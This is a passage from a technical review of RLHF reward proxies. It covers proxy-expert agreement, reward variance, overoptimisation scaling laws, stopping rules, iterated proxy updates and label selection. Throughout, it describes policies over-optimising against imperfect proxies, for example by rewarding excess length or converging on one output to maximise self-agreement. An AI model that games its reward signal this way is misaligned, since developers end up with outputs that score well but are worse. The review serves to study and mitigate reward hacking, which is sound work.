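Ye and Benton find that a clean measurement of the correlation between proxy and expert takes on the order of 1,000 expert samples, a large part of any budget of a few thousand. They estimate the uncertainty with a hierarchical bootstrap, in which they repeatedly redraw prompts at random, redraw outputs within each prompt, and recalculate the correlation to see how much it varies.

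A rough calculation shows why so many expert samples are needed. If the true correlation is 0.5, the estimate from 16 outputs for one prompt has a standard error of about 0.19. Averaging over 50 prompts, which takes 800 expert samples, reduces the standard error to about 0.03. With only six prompts, or about 100 samples, it would be about 0.08. Real differences between prompts would add to both figures. Ye and Benton report that alternative grading prompts typically differ by about 0.1 in their correlation, so someone choosing between them from 100 outputs would often pick the wrong one.

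Noise in the expert's scores also makes a perfect correlation impossible. If the true quality of the stories for a prompt has a standard deviation of 5 points, and Opus 4.1's repeated scores for one story have a standard deviation of 4.5, even a proxy that scored every story at its true quality would reach a correlation of only 5/√(5² + 4.5²), or 0.74. Grading each output several times and averaging the scores removes much of the noise. This is practical for the proxy, and Ye and Benton do it, but each repeated grade from the expert would use up another expert sample.

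They draw three rules of thumb from their runs. The first is that a positive correlation only sometimes leads to higher expert reward. In the later rounds of one story-writing run, expert reward fell even though the correlation was sometimes still positive.

Secondly, when proxies come from similar procedures, the one with the higher correlation with the expert is the better choice. Grading rubrics that agreed better with the expert at the start usually led to a higher maximum PGR. Correlation is less reliable for comparing proxies from different procedures. Some prompts containing worked grading examples also reached high correlations, but the policy over-optimised against them sooner than against rubrics. So a developer can use the correlation to choose among candidate rubrics, but shouldn't rely on it to choose between a rubric and a fine-tuned proxy.

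The third rule is that the correlation declines during training, usually faster when the proxy is easier to over-optimise against. When a proxy was trained only on the expert's numerical scores, each update brought its correlation back up sharply, but both the correlation and the expert reward dropped again within a few hundred steps. They declined much less with a proxy trained on full grading traces. The rate of decline is therefore more informative than the starting value, but measuring it requires training a policy.

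### Accuracy and the spread of scores

Most benchmarks for reward models report accuracy, the share of output pairs that the model ranks in the same order as the expert. In the example with outputs A to D, the proxy ranks four of the six pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 67%. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that even perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee useful training.

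Their argument concerns *reward variance*, which measures how much a reward model's scores vary across the outputs the policy is likely to produce. If all likely outputs receive nearly the same score, training changes the policy very slowly. They prove that the time needed to raise any reward by a given amount, including the true one, is at least on the order of the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

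A second theorem compares two extreme reward models. The first ranks every pair correctly, but training with it can be arbitrarily slow because its scores for likely outputs are nearly equal. The other ranks almost every pair wrongly but gives one excellent output a much higher score than the rest, so the policy quickly learns to produce that output. A third theorem shows that which of two reward models is better can depend on the policy being trained, because different policies produce different outputs.

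The first theorem covers ordinary language models that write one token at a time. The other two assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each possible output. All three assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, so Razin and colleagues also ran experiments. They used a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the initial policy's outputs and outputs from UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset. A sixth kept ArmoRM's ranking but moved its scores closer together. The table shows some of these proxies, with all rewards on a common scale.

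| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's outputs only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The proxy with the perfect ranking raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate proxies. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one imperfect proxy did better than training on ArmoRM directly. With longer training, however, the true reward levelled off sooner when training on proxies and could fall. After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated with reward variance at 0.83 and with accuracy on the policy's outputs at −0.28. Its correlation with a combination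 of the two was 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, and they acknowledge that the relationship with accuracy can differ for other sets of models.

High variance is not enough either. In a further experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own reward, but it was inaccurate and the gain didn't carry over to the true reward. Training with proxies that were accurate on UltraFeedback but not on the policy's outputs also gave poor results and tended to cause over-optimisation. This supports measuring agreement on the policy's current outputs, as advantage correlation does, rather than relying on a benchmark score.

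Advantage correlation, like accuracy, ignores how far apart the proxy's scores are. A proxy that gave outputs A to D scores of 80, 80.1, 79.9 and 80 would still have a correlation of 0.63. GRPO would scale these scores to the same advantages as before, but if the proxy's score for the same output varies by two points between gradings, the advantages are almost entirely noise. Ye and Benton saw proxy rewards approach the top of the scale in the later rounds of rubric training, which leaves little room for differences. A test before training should therefore report how much the proxy's scores vary across outputs for one prompt, compared with how much they vary across repeated gradings of the same output.

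### When an imperfect proxy saves expert labels

Agreement tests show whether a proxy is good enough to use as it is. A developer who intends to correct the proxy also needs to know how many expert samples the correction takes. A student doctor who always confuses the same two treatments will often disagree with an experienced colleague, but a few examples would correct the mistake.

Zhu, De Souza and colleagues (2025), in *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, set out conditions under which cheap preference data provably reduces the need for expert data. They compare two policies, one that is optimal for the expert's preferences and one that is optimal for the proxy's. The conditions are:

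1. The expert policy gives two prompts the same distribution of answers exactly when the proxy policy does. In their medical example, the student and the experienced doctor sort patients into the same groups but may prescribe different treatments.
2. Every distribution of answers that the expert policy uses for some prompt is one that the proxy policy uses for some prompt. The student knows all the right treatments but may give them to the wrong patients.
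3. A small number of dimensions, D, is enough to describe the proxy policy's answer distributions.
4. If the proxy policy's answers to two prompts are similar, so are the expert policy's. The distance between the expert's answers is at most a constant L times the distance between the proxy's.

Under these conditions, the expert policy consists of the proxy policy's components plus a small *adapter* that maps one D-dimensional description to another. Zhu and colleagues propose learning the components from plentiful proxy data, freezing them, and training only the adapter on expert data. The number of expert samples that guarantees an error of at most ε then grows roughly as (c/ε)^D, where the constant c includes L. Without the proxy, the exponent is D′, the much larger number of dimensions needed to describe the prompts. Halving ε multiplies this factor by 32 if the exponent is 5, and by about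 10¹⁵ if it is 50.

Both figures are sufficient sample sizes, so the comparison doesn't prove that learning without a proxy needs that many samples. The analysis also assumes that the first stage has recovered the shared components perfectly. The December 2024 preprint contains no experiments, but a conference poster by Zhu and colleagues gives a small constructed example with five-dimensional prompts and three possible answers, in which the proxy's log-probabilities are the expert's divided by five. This is an easy case, because the proxy ranks the answers in the same order as the expert and only gives them probabilities that are closer together.

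The conditions would be difficult to test on a real proxy because they concern optimal policies over all prompts, which nobody has. The first condition is also weaker than it looks, since it may hold only because a language model hardly ever gives two different prompts exactly the same distribution of answers. The guarantee then depends mostly on the fourth condition. If the proxy barely distinguishes cases that the expert treats very differently, L is large and the guarantee is of little use. The conditions are more helpful for choosing who or what to use as a proxy. Zhu and colleagues expect medical students to meet them for medical questions and untrained crowd workers not to.

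Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, use proxies in another way. People still supply the preference labels, but a policy trained on a proxy can write some of the outputs that they judge. This saves labels if it produces the kinds of answers that the best policy would give, since labels on hopeless answers teach little. The *coverage coefficient* measures how well a policy π does this for the optimal policy π*:

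$$\mathrm{Cov} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

It equals 1 if the two policies are the same and becomes very large if π rarely writes what π* would write. The main result is that, when training includes a KL penalty of strength β,

$$\mathrm{Cov} \le 1 + \kappa\,\frac{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)}{\beta}$$

where J is the average true reward minus the penalty. A policy that scores nearly as well as the best one must therefore also cover it well, so a developer can simply choose the proxy-trained policy with the highest estimated value.

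The proof assumes that rewards lie between 0 and R, that preferences follow a standard statistical model (Bradley–Terry), that the candidate policies include the optimal one, and that none of them strays too far from the starting model. The factor κ grows roughly as e^(2R/β), which is about 22,000 when R is five times β, so the bound can be very loose. Without the penalty the result fails, because two policies can earn almost the same reward while always giving different answers. The proof therefore does not cover Ye and Benton's story setting, which omits the penalty.

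The resulting algorithm collects some labels by ordinary online learning and the rest on outputs from whichever policy currently looks best, choosing among the policies trained on the proxies and one trained on all the labels collected so far. If there are W proxies and the best one yields a policy that falls short of the optimum by Δ, the proxies provide most of the benefit for roughly the first W²/Δ² labels. After that, the algorithm relies mainly on the policy trained on the collected labels.

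Huang and colleagues tested a simplified version of their algorithm on news summaries, with a reward model in place of people. The policy was T5-small, an old model with 80 million parameters, and the proxies were two automatic measures of text similarity and two larger T5 models. After three rounds, the policy's summaries won 54.0% of comparisons (±1.2 points at 95% confidence) with those of a policy trained without proxies. They won 50.6% against those of a policy that relied only on the best proxy, although the algorithm had no advance information about which proxy was best. By the third round, the algorithm had stopped using the proxies because the policy had overtaken them. The gain over training without proxies is real but small, and the experiment doesn't show how many labels the proxies saved.

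## Deciding when to stop training and update the proxy

Proxy reward keeps rising during over-optimisation, so a developer needs expert scores during the run to tell whether training still helps. The developer must decide how often to collect them and how large a fall in those scores should end the run.

### The rise and fall of expert reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how expert reward changes as a policy trains against a proxy. The measurement takes far more judgements than people can supply, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the expert. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and Gao and colleagues trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, without a KL penalty.

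They related expert reward to d, the square root of the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one. The divergence measures how much the probabilities of the policy's outputs have changed. For reinforcement learning, the formula that fitted best was

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant α sets how fast expert reward rises at first, and β sets how fast the gains fade and turn into losses. Expert reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals βd. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is a reward of about 5 at a distance of about 20. Lowering β to 0.20 raises the peak to about 11 and moves it to a distance of about 55. Larger proxies had a lower β and almost the same α, so the policy could train against them for longer and gained more.

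More data also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the proxies substantially, whereas making four passes through the same comparisons was no better than making one. The threshold probably doesn't apply to Ye and Benton's proxies, which are language models that can grade before seeing any expert samples.

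A KL penalty did not raise the policy's expert reward at a given distance. It only made the policy settle earlier, much like early stopping, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Methods that train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the expert's.

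Gao and colleagues trace the two constants to different faults in the proxy. Its scores are noisy, so part of the training goes into outputs that it overrates by chance, which lowers α. They attribute β mainly to the proxy's errors on outputs unlike any in its training data, which the policy begins to write during training. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after the answers have become too long.

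New labels on the policy's current outputs should repair the second fault but not the first. Suppose a developer divides the distance d into k equal stretches and replaces the proxy before each one. Every stretch then adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

In the example with a β of 0.25, replacing the proxy halfway to the peak would raise the reward at the peak's distance from 5.0 to 8.5. Each further replacement adds less, because the benefit grows with the logarithm of k. The calculation assumes that every new proxy is as good on its stretch as the first was, and it must fail when the stretches become very short.

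### How far a given number of labels can take the policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible outputs are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the largest possible gain is

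$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all outputs that could answer a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise the bound and risks over-optimisation, so a developer with few labels should stop sooner.

The bound grows slowly with M. At M = 3,000 comparisons, it is 84% as high as at 100,000 if p is 1, and 61% as high if p is 0.001, where labels on one prompt give little information about another.

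Aouad and colleagues tested the formula by training proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The highest true reward each proxy could achieve closely followed the square root of log M, with an R² between 0.95 and 0.99, although log M itself fitted about equally well for the smallest proxies. They used the proxies to pick the best of up to 8,192 outputs, or to give high-scoring outputs more weight, but didn't train a policy. Gao and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than such selection, so K can't be used directly as a limit for a training run. The formula also assumes that all the labels were chosen in advance, whereas Ye and Benton collect theirs on outputs from the policy as it changes.

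### A check every 50 steps

For the methods that change the proxy's prompt, Ye and Benton train the policy for 50 steps and then have the expert score about 100 of its outputs. If the average score has fallen by less than one standard deviation since the last check, they continue training. Otherwise, they update the proxy. They reuse the scores and critiques from each check to build and test the next proxy prompt.

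They don't specify whether they mean the standard deviation of individual scores or of the difference between two averages. A rough calculation shows that the two differ greatly. Opus 4.1's repeated scores for the same story vary by 4 to 5 points. If the quality of the stories has a standard deviation of 10 points, single scores have a standard deviation of √(10² + 4.5²), or about 11 points. The average of 100 scores then has a standard error of 1.1 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

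A threshold of 11 points would make the rule nearly useless. The uncorrected proxy raised the expert reward for stories by at most 3.1 points, so the policy could lose that whole gain and almost 8 points more before the run stopped. The smaller threshold is more plausible, and the table shows how often a check would stop the run with that threshold.

| True change in expert reward since the last check | Chance of stopping |
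|---|---|
| Rise of 1 point | 5% |
| No change | 16% |
| Fall of 1 point | 36% |
| Fall of 2 points | 61% |
| Fall of 3 points | 82% |
| Fall of 5 points | 99% |

A policy that loses one point every 50 steps may therefore pass several checks in a row, because each check measures only the change since the previous one. Comparing the latest average with those from several earlier checks would show the accumulated loss without any new measurements.

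Using the same prompts at every check would also help. Ye and Benton choose them at random by default, so one check may contain easier topics than the next. If half of the variance in story quality comes from the topic, repeating the prompts reduces the standard error of the difference between checks from about 1.5 points to 1.2. Larger checks would help too, but they need many more expert scores. The expert would have to score about 1,500 stories on random topics at each check to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point fall, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Even checks of 100 stories use two expert scores per training step, compared with 64 under full expert supervision.

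### When over-optimisation came

Over-optimisation against the uncorrected proxy began a few hundred steps into training, but the point at which it began differed considerably between runs. A developer therefore can't find the right stopping point once and reuse it.

Ye and Benton track expert reward because they found over-optimisation difficult to reverse. Detecting it late can therefore do lasting damage, while a false alarm only leads to an unnecessary proxy update. This favours a sensitive stopping rule, at least when updates require few resources.

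With Haiku 4.5, expert reward fell more suddenly and further than with Qwen3-8B, and further updates often failed to improve the proxy's agreement with the expert. A sudden collapse is easy to see in 100 scores, but the policy may have trained on bad rewards for almost 50 steps by then. Checking 25 outputs every 12 or 13 steps would use the same number of expert scores and reveal a ten-point collapse sooner. But the standard error of the difference would double to about 3 points, making gradual declines even harder to notice. The best schedule depends on whether sudden or gradual declines are more likely, and a developer may learn that only from a first run.

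### Warning signs that need no new expert samples

Some collapses can be detected without an expert. A script could have measured the length and language of the stories at every training step and paused the run that collapsed at step 700.

Another method reuses the labels that trained the proxy. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained a policy against one model and scored its outputs with the other. The two models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores. Such a gap is a sign of over-optimisation, but over-optimisation can also occur without a gap, because both models may make the same mistakes. With only 3,000 expert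 samples, halving the data would also make both proxies less accurate.

A plateau in the training reward can be informative. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, using as few as eight problems. They call the reward saturated at the first step where its average reaches 99% of the highest value in the run. The table shows some results from training on eight problems, with gains in test accuracy in percentage points.

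| Model | Test | Saturation step | Gain up to saturation | Largest gain afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH500 | 302 | 29.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH500 | 170 | 32.1 | 0.9 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH500 | 55 | 10.8 | −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Quantum Lock (puzzles) | 150 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | Quantum Lock (puzzles) | 29 | 10.1 | 7.1 |

In mathematics, almost all of the improvement came before saturation. The Llama model saturated within 55 steps, and many of its correct answers came after reasoning that didn't support them, which Rahman and colleagues interpret as memorisation. They advise developers to watch for training reward and test results that are both flat, since more reinforcement learning is then unlikely to help. On the puzzles, the larger Llama model made about 40% of its total gain after saturating at step 29, so a flat training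 reward alone would have been a poor reason to stop.

Their definition can be applied only after a run ends, because the run's highest reward isn't known until then. With a proxy that scores from 0 to 100, a developer could instead track the average score during training. Once the average nears 100, it has little room to rise, so it makes sense to update the proxy without waiting for a failed check.

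The training reward can keep rising even when the proxy is wrong. Rahman and colleagues replaced the correct answers to some of the training problems with the model's own most frequent wrong answers. Llama's training reward in mathematics rose almost identically whatever the share of wrong answers, but its test results got worse once that share reached 50%. When they instead rewarded models for agreeing with the majority of their own answers, Qwen2.5-3B at first improved on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output to maximise agreement. A flat reward can justify updating the proxy early, but detecting that a policy is learning the wrong thing requires an independent judgement.

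### Updating after a failed check or at fixed intervals

When Ye and Benton fine-tune the proxy on the expert's grading traces, they instead update it every 500 or 800 steps for stories and every 250 steps for experiment plans, whether or not expert reward has fallen. These proxies were generally more robust than those given new prompts, and the results didn't depend much on the interval as long as it was reasonable.

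Updating the proxy at fixed intervals uses no expert samples for separate checks, and the samples for each update can also serve as a check. In the story schedule that uses the fewest expert samples, the expert grades 1,500 new outputs at each update after the first batch. Under the earlier assumptions, and treating these scores as independent, the change in average expert reward between two updates has a standard error of about 0.4 points. This is much more precise than a check on 100 outputs, but it is available only every 500 steps.

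Updating at fixed intervals works well when the proxy usually stays reliable for longer than the interval. It would also suit human experts, who could reserve a day for grading in advance. Updating after a failed check is safer when the proxy is fragile or the task is unfamiliar. A proxy trained only on the expert's numerical scores led to over-optimisation within 200 steps of every update. With a 500-step interval, the policy would therefore have trained on harmful rewards most of the time.

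A developer could begin with frequent checks, see how long the proxy stays reliable in several runs, and then set the interval between updates well below the shortest of these times. If the expert answers quickly enough, the developer can also shorten the interval until the proxy updates continuously as new labels arrive.

### Old data, new data and the starting policy

Periodic updating is older than these experiments. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) traces it to Stiennon and colleagues in 2020 and to Bai and colleagues, who updated their models roughly once a week. Crowdworkers compared outputs from the latest policies. Bai and colleagues added these comparisons to the existing ones, trained new reward models on the mixture, and used those to train new policies. They had noticed that their reward models were least reliable at high scores, and suspected that the data contained too few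 good outputs. Because training makes a policy's outputs less varied, they collected comparisons from several versions of the policy at once.

They also tested whether new data helps more than the same amount of old data. They trained one policy with a reward model based on about 44,000 comparisons of outputs from early models. They trained another with a reward model based on the same number of comparisons, split equally among outputs from early models, outputs preselected by a reward model, and outputs from the updated policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Since the number of labels and the training settings were equal, the advantage must come from which outputs people had judged.

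In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared ways of carrying data, reward models and policies from one round to the next. They used a policy with 410 million parameters, proxies with 70 or 160 million, and a seven-billion-parameter reward model as the expert. In each of four rounds, they added preference labels for 1,000 instructions and trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They repeated most experiments with eight random seeds, whereas Ye and Benton used one or two.

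Training the proxy on the pooled data from all rounds gave the best results. Using only the latest data, or a constant-size sample from all rounds, also improved on a single round, but by less. All three options require the same number of expert labels, so the only drawback of pooling is that the proxy takes longer to train. Averaging the scores or weights of successive proxies helped little with the smaller proxies, but with the larger ones, averaging the scores worked almost as well as pooling. For most methods, the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

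Wolf and colleagues found that resetting the policy to the original model at the start of every round was the most robust choice. When they continued from the latest policy instead, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average expert reward at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a point between the previous round's initial and final weights led to steady improvement, but runs that had over-optimised badly still did not recover.

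This may not count against Ye and Benton's procedure, which continues from the current policy, because Wolf and colleagues trained for a fixed 6,000 steps per round and didn't stop when expert reward fell. Their later rounds therefore often began with a damaged policy. They stress that early stopping is important for anyone who doesn't return to the original model. Their results don't show whether continuing is worse than returning to the original model when every round stops before the policy is damaged.

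Restarting training from the original model takes more computation but no additional expert samples, and Ye and Benton recovered the whole gap this way with proxies from later rounds. The new policy will again produce outputs like those from the early rounds, so the proxy must still be able to score them accurately, which is another reason to keep the old data. Saving the policy at every check and going back to a version from before the decline takes less computation. However, a small decline can pass several checks unnoticed, so the last saved version may already be worse than the one before it. Having the expert score a larger batch from each of the last few versions would help choose between them, and those scores could also go into the next proxy update.

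## Choosing which outputs the expert judges

Before each proxy update, the developer has to decide which of the policy's outputs the expert will judge. The simplest choice is a random sample of the policy's current outputs. *Active learning* instead searches for examples that will improve the proxy more. If the proxy already scores a story just as the expert would, paying for a critique of that story seems wasteful. But the search takes extra resources, and it often uses the proxy to choose examples, even though the proxy is what needs correcting.

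### Three rules for choosing stories

In their story setting, Ye and Benton compared three rules for choosing examples for the methods that correct the proxy by changing its prompt. These methods can use only five to ten complete critiques at a time, so the choice of examples ought to matter. With each rule, they chose the examples from a pool of about 100 outputs.

Random selection gives every output in the pool the same chance. The *max-variance* rule looks for outputs that the proxy grades inconsistently. The proxy grades each output s ten times, which gives a set of grades G(s), and the researchers rank the outputs by

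$$V(s) = \frac{\mathrm{std}(G(s))}{\mathrm{mean}(G(s))}$$

The expert then judges only the outputs at the top of the ranking. Ranking a pool of 100 takes 1,000 proxy grades and no expert samples.

The *max-disagreement* rule looks for outputs on which the two judges differ most, measured in advantages:

$$D(s) = \lvert A_{\mathrm{pr}}(s) - A_{\mathrm{exp}}(s) \rvert$$

In the earlier example with outputs A to D, the disagreements are 0.45, 0.96, 0.07 and 1.34, so the critique of D would go into the prompt first. This rule saves space in the prompt, but the researchers need the expert's score for every output in the pool to calculate D(s). Choosing ten stories out of 100 therefore takes 100 expert samples, compared with ten for the other two rules.

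Ye and Benton found that neither search produced proxies with a higher advantage correlation than random selection did, either on the untrained policy's outputs or after 350 steps of training and a fresh round of critiques. Two prompts made from the same examples differed more from each other than the selection rules differed on average. A developer with ten critiques would do better to have several rubrics written from them and test which works best than to choose the ten carefully.

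The result does not exclude a small benefit. If each rule had produced 20 prompts, and their correlations had a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two rules' mean correlations would have a standard error of about 0.03. A true gain of 0.05 could easily go unnoticed. Ye and Benton also compared only correlations and did not train a policy on the proxy from each rule, although correlation is fairly reliable for comparing proxies made in similar ways.

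Weaknesses in the selection rules may explain part of the result. A proxy that always overrates florid prose will give a florid story ten similar grades, so max-variance selection will miss one of the proxy's worst errors. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean also moves low-rated stories up the ranking. A story with an average grade of 40 and a standard deviation of 4 has a V of 0.10, while one with an average of 80 and a standard deviation of 6 has a V of only 0.075, even though its grades vary more.

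Max-disagreement selection finds the expert's errors as well as the proxy's. Opus 4.1's scores are noisy, and a story that happens to receive an unusual score will show a large disagreement. If this noise accounts for a third of the variance in the disagreements, it also accounts for about a third of the average disagreement among the selected stories. Some of the critiques in the prompt would then teach the proxy to reproduce random errors in Opus 4.1's scores.

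### Four ways to collect 200,000 choices

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model with a method that chooses which outputs to have judged. They report that this method, with fewer than 20,000 labels, matched a conventional one that used 200,000.

Each label in their experiment is a choice between two responses to the same prompt. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and trained on real human feedback, makes the choices. It gives the responses rewards R₁ and R₂ and picks the first with probability

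$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

so it sometimes picks the response with the lower reward, as people do. The prompts cover writing, coding, mathematics, summarising and other tasks. The researchers used 200,000 for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation. They measure performance by win rate, the average probability that the simulated judge prefers the trained policy's response to that of the original Gemma model.

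They compared four algorithms, all of which use a reward model as the proxy:

1. *Offline*: the original policy writes all the response pairs. The reward model trains on the judge's choices, and then the policy trains against the finished reward model.
2. *Periodic*: the latest policy writes a new set of pairs after every 400 batches of 64 prompts. The reward model and the policy then train again from their starting weights, with all the choices collected so far.
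3. *Online*: the reward model and the policy both change after every batch of 64 choices. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the judge compares two of them chosen at random.
4. *Information-directed*: this works like the online algorithm, except that a model of uncertainty determines which two of the 16 responses the judge compares.

The online algorithms rely heavily on the reward model between labels. For each choice they request from the judge, they train the policy on eight ordered pairs of responses. Two of these are the pair that the judge saw, once in each order. The other six include the responses that the reward model rates highest and lowest. Half of all the pairs come from prompts for which the algorithm requests no labels in that step.

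### Preventing collapse

Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. A developer could go back to a version from before the collapse or lower the learning rate to delay it, but Asghari and colleagues found that both remedies gave worse final results than a small change to the policy update. Their update for a response Y, paired with a response Y′, is

$$\Delta\theta = \Big(p(Y \succ Y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon\Big)\nabla \ln \pi(Y\mid X) \;-\; \beta\,\nabla \mathrm{KL}$$

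Here p(Y ≻ Y′) is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the judge would choose Y over Y′, and π(Y|X) is the probability that the policy writes Y in response to prompt X. The last term limits how far the policy moves from a running average of its own recent weights. The new part is ε, a small positive number called an *affirmative nudge*.

If the reward model gives Y an 80% chance of winning, then without the nudge Y receives a signal of +0.3 and Y′ a signal of −0.3, so the optimiser pushes Y up as hard as it pushes Y′ down. With an illustrative ε of 0.05, the signals become +0.35 and −0.25. Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge prevents the collapse, but do not explain why. A plausible reason is that lowering one response's probability raises the probability of all others, including nonsense that nobody has judged, whereas raising a response's probability keeps the policy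 close to text it already writes.

### Measuring what the reward model doesn't know

To choose a pair, the information-directed algorithm needs an estimate of where the reward model has too little data to be reliable. Asghari and colleagues attach 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which computes its own reward for a response. Each ensemble member is the sum of a fixed random network and a second network trained on the judge's choices. The members tend to agree on responses like those already judged, because training has corrected for the random part. They disagree on unfamiliar responses, where the random part still affects the reward. The 100 networks increase the number of parameters by less than 5%.

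Sixteen responses form 120 possible pairs. For each pair, the algorithm calculates the probability of a win for Y under each ensemble member Z, then sends the judge the pair for which these probabilities vary most:

$$(Y_*,Y'_*) = \arg\max_{Y,Y'} \mathrm{Var}_Z\big[p(Y \succ Y' \mid X, Z)\big]$$

If all 100 members predict a 50% chance, the variance is zero. The two responses are about equally good, so the judge's choice would be close to random and the reward model would learn nothing from it. If half the members predict 90% and the other half 10%, the average is still 50% but the variance is 0.16, and one choice by the judge will be evidence against half of the ensemble. Max-variance selection, which uses repeated grades from a single proxy, cannot separate these cases as well because it mixes the randomness of grading with uncertainty about the expert's preferences.

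In one example, the prompt asks whether a remark about the water content of vegetables is positive or negative. The pair of responses with the least variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which say the same thing. The pair with the most variance is "positive" and "Neutral.", which give different answers, so the judge's choice shows which reading is right. When a prompt has a short answer, a random draw will often produce uninformative pairs like the first.

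### How much of the gain comes from selection

The tenfold saving comes from comparing the complete information-directed algorithm with the offline one, and the two differ in more than the choice of pairs. The information-directed algorithm also gets judgements on fresh outputs, updates the reward model continuously, uses the nudge, and trains the policy on the best and worst of 16 responses. The saving therefore can't be compared with Ye and Benton's null result, because even their random rule draws on the policy's current outputs.

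The fair comparison is between the online and information-directed algorithms, which collect labels on equally fresh responses. Apart from how they select responses, they differ only in that the information-directed reward model has a slightly more complex output network, which Asghari and colleagues report did not help the other algorithms. They found that periodic and online training did much better than offline training and that information-directed selection made a further large improvement, but they quantified only the total gain. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review from the same year, describes the two simpler algorithms as helpful but unable to close the gap. Selection therefore helped in this experiment, but the tenfold figure overstates its contribution.

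The benefit of fresh outputs is also hard to isolate. The periodic algorithm is otherwise the most similar to the offline one, but it first replaces its policy after 400 batches, or 25,600 choices. The tenfold saving appears at 20,000 choices, before the periodic algorithm has received any labels on outputs from an improved policy.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), gives separate evidence that selection helps. It used a similar uncertainty model to choose queries and reached high performance with far fewer of them. The language model that wrote the responses stayed fixed, so the saving cannot have come from fresh outputs of an improving policy. For the same reason, the experiment did not test whether the reward model would remain reliable when a policy was trained against it.

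### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also expect their algorithm to match, with a million labels, what offline training would achieve with a billion. Nobody has measured this thousandfold gain. They fitted a curve to the win rates of each algorithm and extended both curves:

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here n is the number of labels, a is the number at which the win rate is 50%, and b sets how quickly the remaining losses disappear as n grows. If the information-directed curve has exponent b₁ and the offline curve has exponent b₂, the number of offline labels needed to match the win rate from n information-directed labels grows as n^(b₁/b₂). The projected gain therefore grows as n^(b₁/b₂ − 1).

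For the gain to rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, the fitted slope b₁ must be about 2.2 times b₂. If it were 2.0 times b₂, the gain at a million labels would be 500, and at 1.8 times it would be about 230. A modest error in the fitted slopes therefore changes the estimated gain at a million labels severalfold. The estimate of 1,000 also requires the offline curve to remain accurate up to 5,000 times the largest number of labels in the experiment. The formula assumes that both algorithms would eventually win every comparison, but a policy may well stop improving long before then if its reward model is never trained on the policy's new outputs.

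The Weekly Salt accepts the saving within the simulation but points out that the study relies entirely on one simulator and collects no new human labels, so the result might not carry over to real annotators, other mixes of prompts or stronger starting models. Asghari and colleagues argue that the results are more likely to carry over to people because the simulated judge is built on a much larger model and has more complex preferences than the policy.

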